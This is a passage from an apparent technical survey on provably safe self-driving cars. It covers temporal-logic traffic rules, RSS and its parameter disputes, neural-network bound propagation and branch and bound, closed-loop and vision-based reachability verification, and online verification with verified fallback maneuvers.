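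always [ left(e) ∧ oncoming(o) ∧ (straight(o) ∨ right(o)) ∧ ¬priority(e, o) ⇒ ¬inside(e) ∨ always no-danger(e, o) ],

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The rule applies if the ego vehicle is turning left and the oncoming car is going straight or turning right into the same street. The ego vehicle must then either stay out of the intersection or avoid endangering the other car from then on.

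The team also has to define "endanger." While the ego vehicle is in the conflict area, where the two paths overlap, the other car must not have to brake for the ego vehicle and must not enter the area within the next 1.0 second. The other car counts as having to brake if it slows by at least 1 m/s² with the ego vehicle less than 15 meters ahead. After the other car has left the area, the ego vehicle must wait at least 0.5 seconds before entering. Because the definition includes time limits, the team uses metric temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that can express durations.

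To check a recorded drive, a program uses the positions and speeds to determine whether each basic statement, such as "the ego vehicle is turning left", is true at each time step. It then evaluates the formula on these truth values. Esterle and his co-authors use software to convert each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the values step by step and flags a violation.

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the conflict area from 3.0 to 5.2 seconds into a recording, and the oncoming car enters at 5.9 seconds. The cars never touch, but the drive breaks the rule because the oncoming car enters only 0.7 seconds after the ego vehicle leaves. If the oncoming car had arrived at 6.4 seconds without having to brake, the turn would have followed the rule. A program can check the rule on a recording by looking a second ahead, but a moving car has to work out what other vehicles could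 do.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked recorded traffic at two German intersections regulated by signs against their rules. Almost all drivers gave way when turning left. About 90 percent of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which the team formalized as standing still for three seconds within a meter of the line. Most of the recorded vehicles never faced a stop sign, so the violation rate among those that did must have been higher than about 10 percent. Many drivers rolled through slowly or stopped just past the line.

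The translation leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and crosswalks, and it assumes the ego vehicle has a clear view of the intersection. At the corner with the van, it therefore covers the oncoming cars but not the person in the crosswalk.

### Vague and conflicting rules

Traffic law leaves a good deal to judgment. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, and Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks. They found no figure for cars, so they used the same one. The law also lets drivers pass on the right in dense traffic but gives no usable number for "dense", so the researchers chose eight or more vehicles within 20 meters.

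Some rules contradict each other. German law tells drivers to merge alternately when a lane ends (the "zipper rule"), but it also gives traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way, with no exception for the zipper rule. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes running formalized rules in parallel to find such conflicts before a car encounters them on the road.

When two traffic rules conflict, someone still has to decide which one the car should break. For example, a car that meets a stalled truck on a narrow street may have to choose between crossing a solid line and blocking traffic. One approach ranks the rules in a "rulebook" so that the car breaks the less important one. A proof can show that the car follows the ranking, but not that the ranking is right, which is a legal and political question.

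### Blame and harm

A car that satisfies RSS can still be involved in serious crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe one in which nobody is clearly to blame. The ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle. The ego vehicle can't swerve because there is traffic alongside, so it hits the stopped vehicle. The ego vehicle was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own distance, and the car ahead took no part in the collision.

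RSS partly addresses this problem with its fifth rule. If another road user behaves improperly, the ego vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid a collision whenever it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. But the maneuver is chosen on the assumption that the other road user will carry on as before, and it may be that no maneuver works. The proof that there will be no collisions holds only if all road users follow the rules.

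RSS can also assign blame to the wrong party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that its verdicts are questionable when a driver departs from the proper response and other road users benefit.

Who is at fault may also depend on the standard used. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to check this. The method keeps the other car's path fixed and replaces the tested car's reaction with that of a reference driver, then repeats this for three reference models, one of them RSS. Anyone who reports only at-fault collisions should do something similar. The Apple team, for example, relied on its own judgment when it excused nearly all of its policy's collisions with other kinds of traffic.

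### Disputed parameters

No single set of numbers suits every road. Koopman and colleagues calculated how much distance a car needs to keep from the one ahead when both are traveling at 90 km/h. If both have good grip, the rear car needs about 40 meters. If the rear car is on ice and the car ahead is not, it needs about 700 meters. A car that always allowed for ice would be useless in summer, but it has to allow for ice in winter for the guarantee to hold.

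One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into small pieces, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice", and prove safety in each with its own limits. This makes the proofs useful, but it shifts much of the risk to the part of the system that estimates road conditions, which may misidentify the piece the car is in.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends adjustable values as a way to balance safety and usefulness at a locally acceptable level. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the braking value so that the distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in meters. At 100 km/h, its parameters give 48 meters. Matching the rule makes the result familiar to drivers but doesn't show that the assumed braking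 limits are correct.

*SafeCast* (2025) instead estimates the limits from the recent movements of surrounding traffic, which reduces needless caution. This weakens a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and accepts this for deployment, but derives a looser version, based on physical limits, to generate difficult test scenes.

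The response time is also a parameter. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) consider a car that sends its planning to a remote computer over a wireless link, which slows its response. They add a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous. In the 50 km/h example, suppose the car responds in 0.5 seconds with its own computer and 0.8 seconds with the remote one, and needs 0.05 seconds to switch. Above 33 meters, it can rely on the remote computer. Between 26 and 33 meters, it is in the guarded state, where it keeps using the remote computer but prepares to switch. Below 26 meters, it switches back and makes the proper response. The team tested the method in simulation and on a real car.

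RSS distances can also reveal a danger that a count of collisions misses. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) compares several risk measures on paths planned by neural networks. In one clip, the collision test found no collision within four seconds of the planned path, but the RSS-based score peaked at 3.1 seconds. The paper criticizes RSS scores of this kind because they do not respond to whether a collision actually occurs.

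### Drivers who break the limits

Human drivers often don't keep the distances that these specifications require. Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of merging traffic and found that drivers in Germany followed too closely about 8 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in China. In both countries, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compares real gaps with a three-second rule and reports that drivers fall short of it by about 10 percent on average.

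Following too closely is mainly a problem for the driver who does it. A guarantee for the ego vehicle is more at risk when the car ahead brakes harder than b_max or an oncoming driver takes longer to respond than assumed. Wider limits would cover more of these cases but would make driving more cautious, and no limits can cover everything people do and still let traffic move normally. If the ego vehicle had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, its following distance in the first 50 km/h example would grow from 25 to 37 meters.

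### Rules that nobody wrote down

A checker can only find violations of the rules it contains. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, points out that its proof for two cars on a single lane relies on a "no comet" assumption, which excludes sudden intrusions from outside the scenario. None of the five rules states this assumption. In a city, omitting more ordinary events matters more. For example, a specification that doesn't mention emergency vehicles permits a car to block an ambulance.

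Software can find some missing rules in recorded behavior. *EvoPlan* (2026) extracts temporal-logic rules from recordings and uses them to reject a policy's unsafe actions. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests, this reduced collisions by 71 percent and red-light violations by 77 percent, and raised the overall driving score. The rules are readable, so a person can review them before use. But they describe what happened in the recordings, so the software can't derive a rule from an event that never occurred there. A written rule also doesn't guarantee compliance, since robotaxis have illegally passed stopped school buses.

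### Is driving narrow enough for provable safety?

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a 2024 forum post, argues that driving is a good counterexample to the view that proofs are of little use in the messy physical world. It does not claim that such proofs would make AI safe in general. Driving is a narrower problem because society already has a workable idea of responsible behavior on the road, which RSS expresses mathematically.

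The proposed system has several layers. It runs on a software core that engineers have proved free of certain faults, and its sensors have known failure rates. A neural network may do the driving, but simple, verified code allows only actions that satisfy RSS. According to the post, these layers together would give the car a provable limit on risk.

The post originally stated that, if everyone followed the rules, cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Later edits changed "have" to "cause" and excluded pedestrians who jump out away from a crosswalk, other illegal acts, lightning and meteors. Each correction is reasonable, but each also removes some collisions from the guarantee, which may well no longer cover the child behind the van.

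Sensors are a harder problem for the argument. The post treats estimating hardware reliability as essentially solved and expresses hope that similar guarantees can be extended to perception software. Koopman and colleagues are less optimistic, because a run of bad measurements is always possible and reducing its probability to one in a billion per hour could take more measurements than a car can make before it must act. A network that recognizes pedestrians also has no single failure rate, since its errors depend on the light, the weather and what people are wearing.

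The post is right that a useful proof about driving decisions is possible, and it openly makes that proof conditional on a model of the world. The claim of a provable limit on risk is much stronger. It requires measuring, on real streets, how often the conditions fail, including how often drivers brake harder than assumed or a child runs out from behind a van.

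## Proving properties of the trained network

Once there is a specification, the most direct way to get a guarantee is to prove that the trained network meets it. The weights are fixed after training, so the network is a very long but ordinary formula. A program called a verifier can calculate limits on the formula's output for a range of inputs at once, including inputs that nobody has tried.

Verifiers can already prove properties of small driving networks in situations much simpler than an unprotected left turn. They have proved that one network keeps its distance behind a braking car and that another, in a simplified simulation, usually stops in time for an obstacle.

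### Bound propagation on a tiny network

A typical network alternates between taking weighted sums of numbers and applying a simple function to each sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A network with only two such units is enough to show how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1.

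Suppose a network computes the brake command y = x − ReLU(x − 0.5), where x measures how close an obstacle is. Below x = 0.5, the ReLU term is zero, so y = x. Above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The command rises as the obstacle gets closer and then levels off, so its true range is 0 to 0.5.

Bound propagation finds limits on y without trying individual values of x. Its simplest form passes intervals through the network:

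1. x lies between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The smallest possible difference is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The interval from −0.5 to 1 always contains the true output, but it is three times as wide as it needs to be. An output of −0.5 would require ReLU(x) to be 0, which happens only at x = 0, and ReLU(x − 0.5) to be 0.5, which happens only at x = 1. The interval method still includes −0.5 because it treats the two terms as if they could have different inputs.

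Linear bounds keep the connection. The verifier encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a leading verifier, give the lines for a unit whose input z lies between ℓ and u. If z can't be negative, the unit returns exactly z, and if z can't be positive, it returns exactly 0. If z can have either sign, the unit is called unstable, and

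αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, ReLU(x) is exactly x. The other unit is unstable, with ℓ = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so it lies between α(x − 0.5) and 0.5x. Subtracting gives

0.5x ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

Setting α = 0 gives limits on y of 0 and 1, which are tighter than the intervals, and setting α = 1 gives the true range, 0 to 0.5. Verifiers search for good values of α automatically, but in larger networks even the best values usually give limits wider than the true range.

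Splitting the input removes the slack for any α. For x between 0 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero, so y = x. For x between 0.5 and 1, both units are stable, and the lines give y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together the two halves give the true range, 0 to 0.5. The lines are still needed after splitting, because simple intervals on the upper half give a range of 0 to 1.

For a network with many layers, the verifier works backward from the output. It replaces each unit with whichever line keeps the bound valid, and continues until the formula contains only the network's inputs. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of one backward pass in ordinary training.

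### Branch and bound

Repeated splitting is called branch and bound. In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole input range. If these are too loose to prove the property, it splits the range, computes bounds for each piece, discards the pieces it has proved, and splits the rest again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The choice of where to split matters a great deal, and a common rule is to split the input variable with the largest product of its range and its weight in the current linear bound.

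A verifier can also split on an unstable unit, assuming in one branch that the unit's input is negative and in the other that it is positive. Once it has split on every unstable unit, the network is a linear function in each branch and the answer is exact. But k unstable units can produce 2ᵏ branches.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so no method can be expected to avoid steep growth in computing time in every case. Solutions are easy to check here because, once every unit is set as active or inactive, the rest is a linear problem.

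Finding the answer is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input stands for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause such as "A or B or not C", let t = A + B + (1 − C). The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − t) reaches 1 only when t is at least 1, which for inputs of 0 or 1 means that some part of the clause is true. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network adds ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) for each input x, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 only at 0 and 1. With m clauses and n inputs, the total can reach m + n/2 only if some assignment makes every clause true. A verifier that was always exact and fast could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

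That is the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) found only seven unstable units in the first pass over a 500-unit controller, which leaves at most 128 combinations to check.

### "Not proved" does not mean "unsafe"

Suppose the brake command in the tiny network must never exceed 0.6. The command never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds, but simple intervals can't prove it because they give an upper limit of 1. Showing that a property is false requires a counterexample, so a failed proof like this one leaves the question open. A verifier can therefore return proved, disproved, or unknown, and it usually returns unknown because it ran out of time.

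Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, distinguish two reasons why the result for a set of starting states may be unknown. The set may contain both safe and unsafe states, in which case no bound can prove the whole set safe, or every state may be safe but the bounds too loose to show it. The set must be split in either case, but a mixed set needs a cut along the boundary between safe and unsafe states, while a set with loose bounds needs a cut that narrows the range of actions the network could take.

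### A steering network in fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They used two roads in CARLA, a highway loop and an urban arterial with tighter curves. The networks controlled only steering, and a separate controller held speed at 20 miles per hour. They excluded intersections from the measurements.

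For each road, the team trained one network on clear weather alone and one on a mix of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. In each case, a larger network first learned to copy an expert path-following program, and a smaller one then learned to copy the larger. Only the smaller networks, which have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, had to be verifiable.

The lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car 2.164 meters, so a centered car has 0.668 meters to spare on each side. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δ for T seconds, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

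v²T²Δ/(2L).

At 20 miles per hour and with T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 meters, so the tolerance is 0.84 degrees. The team chose T by looking at when cars on the highway began to leave the lane, and used the same value for the arterial.

To describe bad weather, they rendered each camera position twice, for example once in clear weather and once in fog. A dial s then blends the two images pixel by pixel:

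image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

This reduces thousands of uncertain pixels to one uncertain number. For each position, the verifier divided this number's range into 16 intervals and bounded how far the steering could deviate from its clear-weather value. It then averaged these deviations over the route and compared the average with the tolerance. The team had first judged each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

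The proofs agreed with the simulated drives in ten of the twelve cases, which covered two networks on each of two roads in three kinds of bad conditions. All six highway cases agreed. There the clear-trained network received a certificate for fog, where it stayed in its lane, and none for night or low sun, where it left its lane. Part of that agreement follows from the method, since T came from highway drives. The arterial is a better test, and on it the clear-trained network left its lane in all three conditions and received no certificate for any of them.

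The arterial results also show that checking only full-strength fog can mislead. At full fog, the clear-trained network's average steering deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance, low enough to be certified, but at a fog strength of 0.41 it was 1.01 times the tolerance. Under low sun, the deviation was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A verifier that covers the full range of strengths finds these peaks, which tests at either end of the range miss.

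The fog result calls for caution, though, because the 1 percent excess would disappear if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85. More importantly, the car left its lane on every lap in full fog, even though its computed deviation there was within tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the peak at 0.41, but a car driving in full fog never encounters fog of that strength. A more likely explanation is that a route-wide average misses important errors. Large errors to the left and right can cancel out, and the images come from recorded positions rather than from where the car has drifted. The team has not yet driven the car at intermediate fog strengths.

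The two disagreements came from the mixed-trained network on the arterial, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night but did not receive a certificate for either. The property let the strength differ at each of the 133 camera positions, and the verifier found patterns of strengths that pushed the deviation to 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times at night. The certificates were therefore missing because the network violated the property, not because the bounds were loose. The simulated drives did not reveal these violations because each used a single strength for the whole road, and no single strength pushed the deviation past the tolerance. Real fog is patchy, but its patches are unlikely to match a network's weaknesses at every point.

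The same network received a certificate for low sun, although it strayed 0.67 meters from the lane center there, nearly the entire margin. At night, where it had no certificate, it strayed only 0.30 meters. The certificate limits how much the disturbance changes the steering but doesn't cover how well the network steers without the disturbance.

For each case, the calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating the drives. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at the 133 positions would require 10¹³³ drives, so the method is useful for finding weaknesses. Proving that the car stays in its lane would also require tracking the car from one step to the next.

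### Errors that grow from step to step

In a closed loop, the verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's actions over that set, and calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If no reachable set up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the property holds.

Any overestimate of the car's possible positions after one step enlarges the set of starting positions for the next. Suppose a car is up to 1 meter from the lane center, and at each step the policy corrects half of the offset. After ten steps, the car is within a millimeter of the center. A crude verifier bounds the correction separately, as between −0.5 and 0.5 meters. Adding this to an offset between −1 and 1 gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5, because the calculation leaves out the fact that a car left of center always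 steers right. The range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the verifier can only guarantee that the car is within 58 meters of the center.

Bounding the network and the car's motion together solves this problem. But a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each variable still loses information between steps, such as the fact that the cars that braked hardest are also the slowest. CLIPPER, a verifier built by Akinwande and colleagues, can carry linear bounds through many steps at once. It can also split the set of states at an intermediate step, not just at the start. In two test cases, this made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only at the start into the same number of pieces.

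CLIPPER produced a usable reachable set for ten of 12 standard problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural-network controllers. Four of the 12 specifications are false and so cannot be proved. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight. None of the five other tools in the comparison solved a problem that CLIPPER could not, although one of them, CORA, was faster on three. Verification has become much faster. For a simple model of a car driving to a target, an older tool took four and a half hours, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13.

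The largest problems have 12 state variables, but none of the six proofs is for a problem with more than six variables. Of the two 12-variable problems, the airplane has a false specification, and CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor. CLIPPER also failed on a spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables, so the number of variables is not the only source of difficulty.

The problem closest to everyday driving is adaptive cruise control. The ego vehicle starts 79 to 100 meters behind another car, at about 30 m/s, and the car ahead brakes at roughly 2 m/s². The network has five layers of 20 ReLU units. CLIPPER took half a second to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 meters plus the distance the ego vehicle travels in 1.4 seconds.

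The proof assumes that the car ahead follows one fixed braking command, so the set W of possible behaviors has only one member. It ends after five seconds, when the car ahead is still moving at about 23 m/s, and doesn't cover what happens if that car keeps braking. The verifier also checks the gap only every tenth of a second, using a simplified formula for the motion in between. A proof for real traffic would have to allow for harder and less regular braking and continue until both cars had stopped.

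### Proofs for networks that use cameras

The cruise-control network receives exact positions and speeds. Verifying a network that receives camera images also requires a description of which images are possible in each state, and no formula provides one. Few studies deal with camera images directly, as *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) points out.

Research on image networks usually considers a set of images in which every pixel can change by a small amount, independently of the others. This set is easy to describe but represents road conditions poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. Limits wide enough to cover that change also admit images that look like static, and a network may well fail on those. They instead describe how each object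 in the image moves and rotates. Their method gave useful reachable sets for three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but the sets became looser over longer horizons and usually at higher image resolutions. The method also requires a scene that can be divided into separate objects with known motions.

A more common approach is to train a second network to generate the camera image for a given state. The verifier then analyzes the image generator, the driving network and the car's motion as one system. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 meters away at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, sets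 the brakes 20 times a second.

The team divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER alone settled 1,116 of those, and the newer procedure settled all 3,868. In total, the newer procedure proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a collision in the other 3,464. Most of those collisions are due more to the car's limited braking than to bad driving. With the benchmark's full braking of 7.9 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 meters to stop, so no controller could avoid a crash from many of the starting states.

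This is a complete answer for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the developer would have to repeat it after every retraining.

The main limitation is that the result holds only for generated images. The team measured how closely a generator's images resemble simulated camera frames, but no proof extends the result to those frames, let alone to images from a real camera. If the generator never produces glare on a wet road, the proof doesn't cover it. The generator used for the complete result varies its images through a few random numbers with no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of conditions the proof covers. The team therefore built a second generator, for color images, whose adjustable inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. After 550 hours with this generator, the verifier had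 decided over 80 percent of the cells, and nearly all the rest were still unanalyzed.

Geng and colleagues removed the variation, so their generator produces exactly one image per state. For their braking system, this made the bounds on the safety margin about four times tighter than with a generator that uses random inputs. However, the proof covers only one fixed set of viewing conditions. When the team also allowed two properties of the brakes to vary, 55.55 percent of the starting set was still undecided after 800 seconds on an ordinary processor. They found that, on average, 78 percent of the excess width of the bounds in the braking case came from the generator and the driving network, and the rest from the car's motion.

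A proof can also leave out images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the camera system's estimate of the state is wrong by at most a stated amount, then look for the worst error within that limit at every moment. In the braking example, one might assume that the estimated distance is always within 1 meter of the true one. This makes the proof much easier to understand, but someone must then justify the limit. A 1-meter limit doesn't cover a network that overlooks an obstacle altogether, and little could be proved with a limit large enough to include that case.

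### From these results to a left turn

Network size is one obstacle to verification. The cruise-control network has fewer than 2,000 weights, while the policy that Apple's team trained by self-play has three million, even though it doesn't process camera images. Each case also takes longer to verify with a larger network. On the color version of the braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating distance. In about ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 120 cells with a network of 98,000 weights and 10 cells with one of 1.73 million. The larger network was more than twice as accurate. It also uses attention, a mechanism common in recent driving models, and computing bounds for attention efficiently remains an open problem.

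Developers can design networks to be easier to verify. In the steering study, spreading the same number of units over more layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider, so the team put more units in each layer instead of adding layers. Developers who design networks this way may have to give up some driving quality to get a proof.

Verification takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Cutting two variables into 100 ranges each gives the 10,000 cells of the braking problem. At the left turn, describing the position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle, one oncoming car and one pedestrian already takes 12 variables, and cutting each of them into 100 ranges would give 10²⁴ cells. Splitting only where necessary produces far fewer cells, but their number still grows steeply with the number of variables. Xiaomi's policy takes up to 96 other road users as input.

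More computing power would help, but it would not settle which scenes the proof should cover. The fog dial runs between two pictures of the same empty road. For the corner with the van, the set of images would have to include different vans, clothing, shadows, reflections and sun positions, and there is no agreed mathematical description of this variation. A set that is too small omits scenes that occur on the road, while one that is too large includes images no camera could produce, and the verifier may reject a good policy because of them.

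Other road users raise a similar problem. The obstacle in the braking study stands still, and the car ahead in the cruise-control problem can't respond to anything, but an oncoming driver at the left turn may slow down to let the ego vehicle through or speed up to close the gap. A verifier can allow for both by letting the driver choose any acceleration within limits at every step. But if the driver can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², the other car's position becomes uncertain by about 37 meters in each direction after five seconds, and a policy that relies on ordinary courtesy will fail the check. Replacing the limits with a model of how drivers react would narrow the range, but the proof would then depend on real drivers behaving like the model.

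For these reasons, much of the work on urban driving relies on checking each path the network plans before the car follows it, rather than on proving properties of the network itself.

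## Keeping a verified fallback maneuver at every moment

Online verification checks each planned path just before the car follows it. It needs to cover only one scene at a time, unlike a proof about the network. The verifier checks the path, not the network that produced it, so it works as well for a network with three million weights as for one with two thousand. A developer can also retrain the network without repeating any proof, even if the verifier runs during training.

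In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested an early version of this approach on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. They considered the car safe only if the space it might occupy never overlapped with the space other road users might occupy. The space other road users might occupy grows quickly with time, so checking a long path this way may rule out much of what a car needs to do in a city. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff avoid this problem by verifying only the next part of the path, together with a fallback maneuver the car can carry out if the rest turns out to be unsafe.

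### Where other road users could be

Set-based prediction computes a reachable set for each road user, rather than the most likely path that many planners predict. The set covers everywhere the road user could be under stated limits. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, assume that other drivers have a known maximum acceleration, stop accelerating at a set top speed and never reverse. They also assume that drivers keep a safe distance, change only into lanes with the same direction of travel, and don't speed up while someone is overtaking them.

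Suppose an oncoming car travels at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and has a top speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). After one second, it will have covered between 7.5 and 12.4 meters. The range is 10 to 26 meters after two seconds and 10 to 40 meters after three, because the car may have stopped or reached its top speed. The verifier then adds the car's size and the uncertainty in its measured position to each range.

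These limits come from Pek and Althoff's test drives. The same settings assume that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, so the guarantee does not cover a running child. The prediction can adapt to a road user who breaks a rule, for instance by no longer assuming that a speeding car will obey the speed limit. But it adapts only after the violation, when the self-driving car may already be relying on a fallback that the verifier approved under the old assumption.

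### One cycle of checking

A planned path includes its timing, so the verifier knows where the car would be at each moment. In every cycle, it does the following:

1. It computes the reachable sets of all road users over the next few seconds.
2. It finds the last point on the planned path from which the car can still avoid all of them by braking or swerving.
3. It plans a fallback maneuver from that point to a state in which the car can remain safe.
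4. If the first part of the path and the fallback both avoid every reachable set, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the plan from the previous cycle, including that plan's fallback.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches the left turn at 10 m/s, with 0.4 seconds until the next check and brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s². It travels 10 × 0.4 = 4 meters before the next check, and stopping from there takes 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 meters. It therefore needs at least 10.25 meters before the conflict area to keep the option of stopping.

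At 12 meters, the verifier can approve another 0.4 seconds of driving even if an oncoming car is close, since the ego vehicle could still stop afterwards. At the next check, only 8 meters remain, and the ego vehicle must either brake or have a verified way through. If it needs three seconds to clear the conflict area, the oncoming car from the example above must be more than 40 meters from that area, the farthest it is assumed to travel in that time. A driver doing 70 km/h would cover 58 meters, so the approved turn could end in a collision.

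### The induction argument

Induction over the cycles proves that the car always has a verified plan. At the start, the car is standing still in a safe place, and its fallback is to stay there. Now suppose the car is following a verified plan in some later cycle. If the next plan passes the check, the car switches to it. If the next plan fails, or the check takes too long, the car continues with the old plan, whose fallback still leads to a safe state. In both cases, the car has a verified plan for the following cycle.

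The old fallback stays valid because it avoids the reachable sets from the earlier cycle, which contain every position the other road users could reach, whatever they have done since. A fallback checked only against their most likely paths lacks this guarantee. If an oncoming driver does something unlikely, the new plan may fail just as the fallback becomes unsafe.

The proof holds whatever the policy does, but it requires that other road users keep to the assumed limits, the sensors detect everyone who comes into view, and the car follows its planned path closely. Pek and Althoff note that a verifier could cover small steering and braking errors by treating obstacles as slightly larger, but they leave the details to other work.

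### Invariably safe sets

A fallback has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. Pek and Althoff define the invariably safe set at time t as the collision-free states from which the car can avoid collisions at every later time. Put recursively, a state is safe if the car can reach another safe state from it without a collision.

Pek and Althoff start the recursion with the car standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in a place where traffic rules allow it to stand. They then work backward in small time steps, each time adding the states from which the car can reach the set they already have. Computing the whole set would take too long during a drive, so the verifier uses a subset it can compute quickly, made up of the states in which the car has enough room either to brake or to swerve into a free lane. Leaving out some safe states makes the car more cautious but doesn't weaken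 the guarantee.

Swerving can take less room than braking. In the test drives, the planner could brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 8 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds for either. With these limits, a car at 50 km/h needs about 28 meters to stop for a stationary obstacle, but about 17 meters to move into a lane 3.5 meters to the side. Below about 27 km/h, braking takes less room.

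At an intersection, the safe set must exclude the area where traffic crosses. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, allows a fallback to end only before or after the intersection, so that the car never stops in the path of crossing traffic.

The corner with the van makes this harder because the crosswalk lies just beyond the oncoming lane. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the van while the ego vehicle is crossing that lane, stopping could leave the ego vehicle in front of oncoming traffic. Before it enters the lane, the ego vehicle therefore needs either enough room to stop between the lane and the crosswalk or proof that no pedestrian can reach its path before it has passed.

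### Tests in recorded traffic and on a test track

The best-known study of this method is *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which Pek, Althoff and two colleagues published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2020. They recorded real situations in city traffic and replayed them to the algorithm, which never proposed an unsafe path, according to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*. The result depends on other road users driving legally.

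Pek's doctoral thesis, from the same year, describes three replays of traffic recorded in Munich. In one, the ego vehicle has to turn left across the path of oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. Between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds into the scene, the verifier could not rule out a collision inside the intersection, so the fallback was to stop before it. Once the cyclist had passed, the verifier accepted the planned turn, and the ego vehicle went ahead of the oncoming traffic. The prediction assumed that one oncoming car would not turn right, because this would have brought it too close behind the ego vehicle, so the guarantee did not cover the case where the driver turned anyway.

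Pek then replaced the planner with one that ignored all other road users. The verifier still prevented collisions at the intersection and in a scene with a pedestrian. At the intersection, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² and stood still for less than two seconds. This is good evidence that the method doesn't rely on a sensible planner, although it comes from only two scenes, in which the recorded road users could not react to the car.

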